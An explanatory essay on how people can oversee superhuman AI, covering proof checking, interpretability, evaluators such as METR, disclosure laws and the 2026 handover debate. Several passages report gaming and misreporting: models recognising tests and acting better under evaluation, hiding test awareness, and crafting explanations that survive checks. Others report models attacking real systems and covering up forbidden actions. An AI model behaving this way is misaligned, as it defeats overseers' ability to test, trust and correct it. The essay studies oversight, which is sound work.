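The method works for much more than maps, because computer scientists can translate any claim with a quickly checkable proof into a colouring puzzle. In principle, a lab could prove that it had a Lean proof of a theorem, up to some stated length, without showing anyone a line of it. The puzzle for a proof as long as the Riemann proof would be enormous, but cryptographers have since found more efficient methods.

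The outsider must still know what the lab is proving. If the lab proved it could break a named type of encryption, attackers would learn where to look. The lab could reduce this danger by proving it could break at least one of several types, without revealing which. But no zero-knowledge proof would show that the lab's staff understood their own attack. Alpöge could have shown that he had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis even if he couldn't explain it.

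### The elliptic-curve seeds

Some outsiders suspected for years that a US cryptographic standard hid a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that its designers could exploit. The standard uses elliptic curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. When NIST published its curves in 2000, it gave a 160-bit "seed" for each one, which anyone could hash to derive b. This made it impractical for the designers to choose a weak curve first and work back to a seed, but they could still have tried seeds until one gave a curve they knew how to break. The seeds came from the NSA "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

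The suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. But the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than 15 years.

The best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and that nobody remembered the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the origin of the seeds. He explained at the time that certificates based on these curves secure much of the web. If the story had been right, people could have found the words as DeBono found the title, by hashing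 plausible jokes.

In October 2026, ten researchers at Anthropic solved the puzzle with Claude and found no joke behind the seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the seeds were generated. A program read the time from the computer's clock and used it to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator. It took the output 20 bytes at a time and rejected any seed that gave an unsuitable curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to check the claim.

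This makes a backdoor much less plausible. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant one that needed a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. There are about 2²⁶ seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, roughly a trillion times too few. Valsorda allowed for 16 curves because the procedure gives about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others.

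People who suspected a backdoor thought that insiders knew where the seeds came from and were hiding it. The NSA did withhold an explanation in 2000, but by the time people went looking for one, the insiders they could ask had apparently forgotten it, and the version they remembered was wrong. Solinas would have failed a test of whether he could teach an expert where the seeds came from, even though the answer was a short program that any programmer could read.

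The material needed to find that answer had also been public since 2000, because drand48 was a standard generator and NIST had printed the seeds. Once someone thought of the clock, a computer could try every second of those two years. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, while noting that they are about to be retired in favour of post-quantum signatures.

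## How can people oversee what they cannot understand?

Suppose a government asks a superintelligence to redesign the national electricity grid, and the developers publish everything, including the plan, the AI's written reasoning and the model itself. Engineers study the plan but cannot explain why it should work. The government still has to decide whether to build it, and voters whether to re-elect the government.

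### Judging the results

People could judge an AI by its record rather than its reasoning. They would check how each of its past decisions turned out and estimate how often it goes wrong.

If failures are rare, a track record has to be very long to reveal them. A system that causes a disaster in a proportion p of its decisions will get through n independent decisions without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 decisions without a disaster, people can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 330. A country might redesign its grid once in a generation, so the government would have to rely on simulations and smaller decisions, which may not resemble a full redesign. The results may also come too late, since a badly designed grid could run well for ten years before failing in an unusual storm.

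An AI's record is misleading if the AI behaves better during tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was partial, so even that figure may be too low. The testers had to examine the model's internal activity before they could interpret its results.

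### Checking a precisely stated claim

For some claims, a proof that passes a proof checker can replace a record. Nobody has to understand the proof, as the Riemann case showed, as long as somebody understands the claim.

Grid engineers commonly require that the loss of any single component not cause a blackout. The AI could give a valid proof that its plan meets this requirement, but the plan might still fail in a storm that brought down two lines at once. Similarly, a program proved to return its list in alphabetical order might return an empty list every time, unless it is also proved to keep every item.

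OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof at first had a weakness of this kind. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and half of a Millennium Prize problem is to show that a quantum version of it exists mathematically in four dimensions. Any such theory must obey certain axioms, but much simpler theories obey them too. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already used Lean to prove that a "free" theory, in which particles never affect each other, obeys a standard set of axioms in four dimensions. A theorem must therefore establish both that a theory obeys the axioms and that the theory is Yang–Mills. OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish the second, according to its reviewers, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

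Most public decisions have no formal claim to check. To write "this plan is fair to rural customers" in Lean, someone would first have to settle what fairness requires, which is often what people are arguing about.

### Asking a panel of experts

The reviewers were a committee of Michael Douglas, David Gross (the chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. OpenAI had approached them with an unexpected and unsolicited claim. There was a 1,147-page written version as well as the Lean proof, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

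The committee began by checking the submission rather than trying to work out why the proof succeeds. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched those physicists and mathematicians use, and that the Lean proof agreed with the written one. When they found the theorem too weak, they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They accepted the result but criticised OpenAI's material for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction relies on.

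Lean could not have found either fault, because it has no information about which theorem OpenAI announced or who had an idea first. The committee could find them because physicists had spent decades deciding what Yang–Mills theory is. If a superintelligence proved something about a theory it had invented, experts would have no standard definition to compare with its version.

Panels are also slow. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October, and by 25 November the committee had reported on the first submission but still had others to assess. If each of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October had needed five experts for a month, reviewing them would have taken 155 person-years. Most probably needed much less, but the hardest results in a field all go to the same few specialists.

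The committee also withheld the material from other researchers while it worked, and mathematicians pressed it to publish. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because readers then get a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. Until physicists agree on a policy, they will release whatever they receive. On 25 November they published everything they still had, marking each item as unassessed.

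### Asking the AI to explain

An AI system could explain the grid plan to each reader at that reader's level and answer questions for as long as anyone liked. The danger is that the explanation might persuade people without describing why the AI made its choices.

Suppose the plan puts a substation in a town, and the AI explains that land is cheap there. That may be true and sensible but have played no part in the choice. People can test the explanation by raising the town's land price in the data and asking for a new plan. If the AI still picks the town, cheap land was not decisive. But reasons can interact, so people may need to change several at once, and 20 reasons, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. An AI that recognized the test could also pick a different town to make its explanation look true.

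Training could make the problem worse. If developers reward explanations that people rate highly, they reward whatever people find convincing. People would probably give poor ratings to an accurate account of a plan they couldn't understand.

Overseers can also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

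### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an AI model, so that overseers don't have to rely on the model's own explanations. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret, then describing how those parts work together to produce behaviour.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company needed help with current problems. Its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

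These decisions suggest that a complete explanation will not arrive in time to oversee the first superintelligence, if one is built soon. They are weaker evidence that such an explanation is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field became pessimistic for bad reasons. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and this and similar cases convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata mostly blames flaws in that model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

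Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, people could understand every neuron and still not understand the grid plan, just as someone can follow any single line of the Riemann proof without knowing why the theorem is true.

Tools that give only partial understanding may still be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first takes a list of numbers representing the original model's internal state at one moment and turns it into a written description. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

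This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, and an invented detail may do no harm if the second copy learns to ignore it. Still, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

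Even if a perfect monitor of this kind showed that the AI was not trying to deceive the government, the AI's advice about the grid could still be wrong.

### Can AI judge AI research?

If human experts cannot judge the plan, the government could ask other AI systems to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do a similar task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

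Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions. For each question, four safety researchers scored a group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The study kept only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs.

The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, each researcher's preferences matched those of the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 68% for confident judgements after discussion. On the final 92 pairs, a human researcher would match the label 77% of the time, by the study's estimate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

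Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If a dozen models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% more than a third of the time. Fable's lead over the other models is therefore weak evidence of real ability, and luck could easily explain almost all the models' scores. Fable scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it.

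In the same study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at general tasks for AI agents. Getting better at those tasks therefore does not seem to improve this kind of judgement. However, the study used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor Fable had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might improve both scores, so the study is better evidence about quick judgements than about careful reviews.

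The test also measures agreement with people, which is different from being right. Suppose the human label is correct with probability h, the model is correct with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m).

If h is 0.8, a perfect judge would score only 80%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about two-thirds of the time. A score near 50% cannot be a sign of superhuman judgement unless the human labels are little better than guesses. But the government's labels for the grid plan would be that poor. If people cannot tell good plans from bad ones, they cannot produce reliable labels for such a test, so they will have to judge the AI reviewers on easier cases and hope that the reviewers' skill carries over.

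### Must citizens be able to assess the reasons?

Now suppose the plan determines which towns lose power first in a shortage. Residents of those towns will want to know why, and the AI's excellent record does not tell them. One argument holds that the government would wrong these people even if the plan were the best available:

1. A government forces people to obey decisions they disagree with.
2. It may do this only for reasons that those people could examine and dispute.
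3. Nobody can examine the superintelligence's reasons.
4. A government therefore may not force people to obey the superintelligence's decisions, even good ones.

The second step draws on a tradition in political philosophy associated with John Rawls, who thought that citizens should justify basic political decisions to each other with reasons that others could reasonably accept. David Estlund makes the related point that knowing best what people should do does not give anyone the authority to make them do it. Danaher's worry about opaque algorithms, from the previous section, applies the same idea to machines.

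The usual reply is that democracies already defer to experts. Few voters can follow the statistics in a drug trial or the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. If the second step requires each citizen to assess the reasons personally, it also counts against much of modern government.

But citizens rely on more than one expert. Other experts can read the same trial and object in public, and a voter who can't follow the statistics can still notice that specialists disagree. If no human expert understands the superintelligence's plan, no human can raise an informed objection to its reasoning. Rival AI systems might, but TASTE gives little reason to rely on them yet, and systems with similar training could all make the same mistake.

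People trust some things that no expert fully understands, and this can be reasonable. Surgeons began using ether widely after 1846, and scientists still cannot completely explain how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Doctors rely instead on the records of a vast number of operations.

But anaesthetics have advantages the grid plan lacks. Doctors usually see quickly when something goes wrong, most patients can refuse, and ether does not behave differently because someone is testing it. A grid plan binds everyone connected to the grid, and its worst flaws may stay hidden for years. The reply from expertise therefore works fairly well for repeated decisions with quick, measurable results, but badly for one-off decisions that bind everyone.

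Citizens might instead assess the reasons for trusting the process. They could choose the AI's goals, ask what tests it had passed, and vote to abandon the plan later. This would satisfy a weaker version of the second step. But the right to abandon the plan would be of little use unless people still knew how to run a grid without the AI.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and for democratic decisions about their limits, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for making those decisions.

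### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The argument began on 25 November with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity would safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should.

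Supporters of giving AI control argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Judging by results suits cars because they make huge numbers of similar trips and crashes are easy to count, but it applies less well to a decision that a country makes once.

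Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of decisions on which people's lives depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expected one thought it would be good.

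Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..."

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says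 he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

None of these executives publicly defended letting AI govern, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. Designing a power grid is a task, but the same plan can also determine which towns lose power first, which is governing. If nobody understands the plan, people may not notice the political decisions in it.

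On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a way to avoid the problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. If the limits worked, people might never face a plan like the one for the grid.

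OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. But perplexity does not measure whether people can follow what a model does, and two models with the same score might differ greatly in how easy they are to follow. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, has the same title as OpenAI's post.

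The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's post was excellent and also opposes a handover. But Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He expects very strong pressure to hand over control once a superintelligence exists, because every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He argues that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if people cannot find a good plan even for one that shares their values.

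## How can the public oversee what is kept from it?

Suppose now that the government's engineers fully understand the grid plan, but the government refuses to publish it because it would show a saboteur which substations to attack. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) describes this kind of dilemma, in which a policy works only if it is secret, but citizens can't judge it unless it is public.

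Elections don't remove the dilemma. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, points out that voters, or the government's rivals, must have enough information to judge its performance, even under theories of democracy in which voters need only choose between competing teams of politicians.

### Publishing the decision to keep a secret

Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret if they are open about the decision to do so. Citizens can then argue about whether the secrecy is necessary, how much it should cover and when it should end. For example, the public knows that police forces use unmarked cars and can debate the practice without knowing which cars they are.

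The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses a related test from Immanuel Kant, which an action passes if someone could openly state the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. A government could openly say that it hides the grid's weak points from saboteurs, but not that it hides which towns will lose power first so that their residents won't object. However, officials can apply Kant's test privately and decide that they have passed, whereas Thompson wants an actual announcement.

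His answer fails for deep secrets, which outsiders do not know exist, because citizens cannot debate a decision they have not heard about. General rules announced in advance can partly fix this. For instance, a lab could promise that whenever it withholds an attack on encryption, it will tell the public within three months that it is withholding something. The rule would cover future discoveries of that kind, but not kinds that nobody had thought of, and people hiding an abuse would probably ignore it. So someone outside also needs the power to search without knowing in advance what there is to find.

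### Legislators with security clearances

In 1946 the US Congress gave that power to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to guess what to ask. Unlike most joint committees, the committee could also send bills to both chambers.

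The committee had real influence. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build it anyway, and Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. Elected politicians took part in a decision that voters knew very little about. The little they knew came partly from another committee member, Edwin Johnson, who had let slip on television that scientists were working on a far more powerful bomb.

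Critics said the committee grew too close to the nuclear programme it oversaw. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that it had come to help run the programme as well as supervise it. Its members generally wanted more weapons and more reactors. Members who help run a programme get to know it well, but they are poor judges of whether it should be smaller. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

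Legislators who object may be unable to say why. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law and that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out. He could not lawfully describe the interpretation, so the public knew that a secret existed but could do little with that knowledge until Snowden leaked documents two years later.

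### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually have no legal right to inspect an AI company, so they depend on an invitation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can.

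The fullest test so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

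METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

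METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. AI's share matters because an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, so acceleration from hiring more people would not count.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them. This is close to what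 Thompson recommends, since readers know that a secret exists, roughly what it concerns, and why the company is keeping it.

### What a reader can still check

Readers can compare the published estimate with the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

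Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing to sell shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A well-informed outsider could therefore reach roughly the same conclusion from the redacted report.

Readers can also see how fragile the estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less specialised for these tests than its rivals' models.

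The public cannot repeat tests on models it does not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that hard to believe, but outsiders have to trust those scores.

The public also has to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis may matter more for forecasting an intelligence explosion than the estimate of the current pace.

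METR's access made the clearest difference to one sentence in Anthropic's public risk report in August, which described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already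 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Can an invited guest be a check?

Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the assessment, one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

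METR did criticise Anthropic in public, which a captured evaluator would probably avoid. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The cancellation shows that Anthropic controlled the agenda, but not that it was hiding a bad result, since METR had not yet reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions.

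Who chooses the material an evaluator sees can matter more than the amount. Suppose a company has 200 internal test results, 10 of them alarming. An evaluator who picks 20 at random has about a 34% chance of seeing no alarming results. With 60 picked at random, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If the company picks the results, the evaluator could read 190 of them without seeing an alarming one.

Legal authority to demand records would help, though it does not guarantee independence. Bank supervisors have that authority, but David Beim's 2009 report for the New York Federal Reserve found that they often deferred too much to the banks. The US Congress could also demand what METR had to leave out of its report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report, and he supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

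### Employees who speak up

Employees know where to look, and they can report things that a company would never choose to show an evaluator. But they may have a lot to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back shares after journalists reported on the agreements.

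California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell those who use it how their reports are being handled.

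These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher on an ordinary training team may have to rely on more general laws. They do not cover disclosures to the press. If the federal government classified a discovery, an employee who gave the details to a state official could face prosecution.

A whistleblower also has to know that something is wrong. As AI systems take over research, fewer employees may know enough about a project to report a problem. Laws that protect the remaining employees cannot make up for this loss of witnesses.

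### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to report even if no one has asked or complained. The table summarises the main rules for developers of the most capable models as of early December 2026.

| Rules | In force | Time allowed to report an incident | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Covered, but risk summaries go to the state |
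| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Covered in similar terms |
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Act's duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly outside the rules |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's controls. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

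The public does not see those summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This requirement discourages what Thompson calls deep secrets. Companies must also keep the unredacted originals for five years.

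Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

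The EU's code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting one of the most capable models on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Act covers models that reach the EU market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for a company's internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act would therefore mostly not apply to a model that only helps researchers in California build its successor, although it would apply to the successor once the company sold it in Europe.

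This gap matters because labs often use new models for AI research before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would like outsiders to have better indicators of how automated AI research is becoming, but warns that these may not settle the question because experts start from different assumptions about how the research works.

Anthropic has disclosed some of this voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased "Model 2" in the August report, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. If progress has doubled in speed, a one-month-old report is as out of date as a two-month-old report used to be.

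None of these rules clearly required the labs to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly depends on death, injury or a model dangerously deceiving its developer, so a mathematical discovery that has hurt nobody does not fit. The rules also do not require a company to announce that its research has doubled in speed, unless this affects something else it has to report.

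### The proposed Manchester Compact

A national law also cannot require a lab in another country to report. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for international agreement that people must keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its provisions on disclosure would cover which risks and incidents should be reported, as well as independent checks.

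Nuclear power provides a precedent. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, more than two and a half days after the explosion and only after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. But radiation crosses borders, so other countries can detect an accident. A cryptographic discovery in a foreign lab may leave no trace, so a country could break a similar promise about AI without anyone noticing. The independent checks may therefore matter more than the promise to disclose.

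The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. If the G20 countries agree only on principles, companies will have no new legal duty until governments write those principles into law.

### Boards that review dangerous discoveries

Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish immediately, but the discoverer may be the wrong person to decide how long to wait. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that they publish without the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, it recommended publishing both in full, though its members were split over one.

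The board could only advise, and it saw the work after the experiments were finished and journal reviewers had read the papers. It also changed its mind, which was uncomfortable for anyone who wanted a clear rule. But the two recommendations at least made the dispute public, and scientists could argue about the reasons.

A US government board does a similar job for software flaws. When an agency finds a flaw in a widely used program, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. The White House published the rules for these decisions in November 2017, but not the flaws. Earlier that year, hackers had released an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and others used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft.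 Publishing the rules lets people debate such choices, but they still can't check how the board decides a particular case.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice result, is independent of government, and its members serve in a personal capacity. They review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected.

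Some of the group's members helped design the lattice methods that Anthropic's result concerned. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, worked on the schemes behind both of NIST's main lattice standards. These designers are among the people best able to assess an attack on their methods, but they may also want the methods to survive. Including members from many institutions reduces this problem. A larger weakness is that labs don't have to consult the group, so a company could take a finding only to the NSA.

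### Dates for release

A release date limits how long anyone can keep a secret without having to justify it again. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if it hasn't been fixed. The deadline works because makers believe the team will enforce it. In January 2015 the team published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, and Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk.

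Governments allow themselves more exceptions. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the president certified that releasing a record would do serious harm. When the deadline came in October 2017, President Trump postponed the release of many records, and President Biden later did the same. The government was still releasing large numbers of them in 2025.

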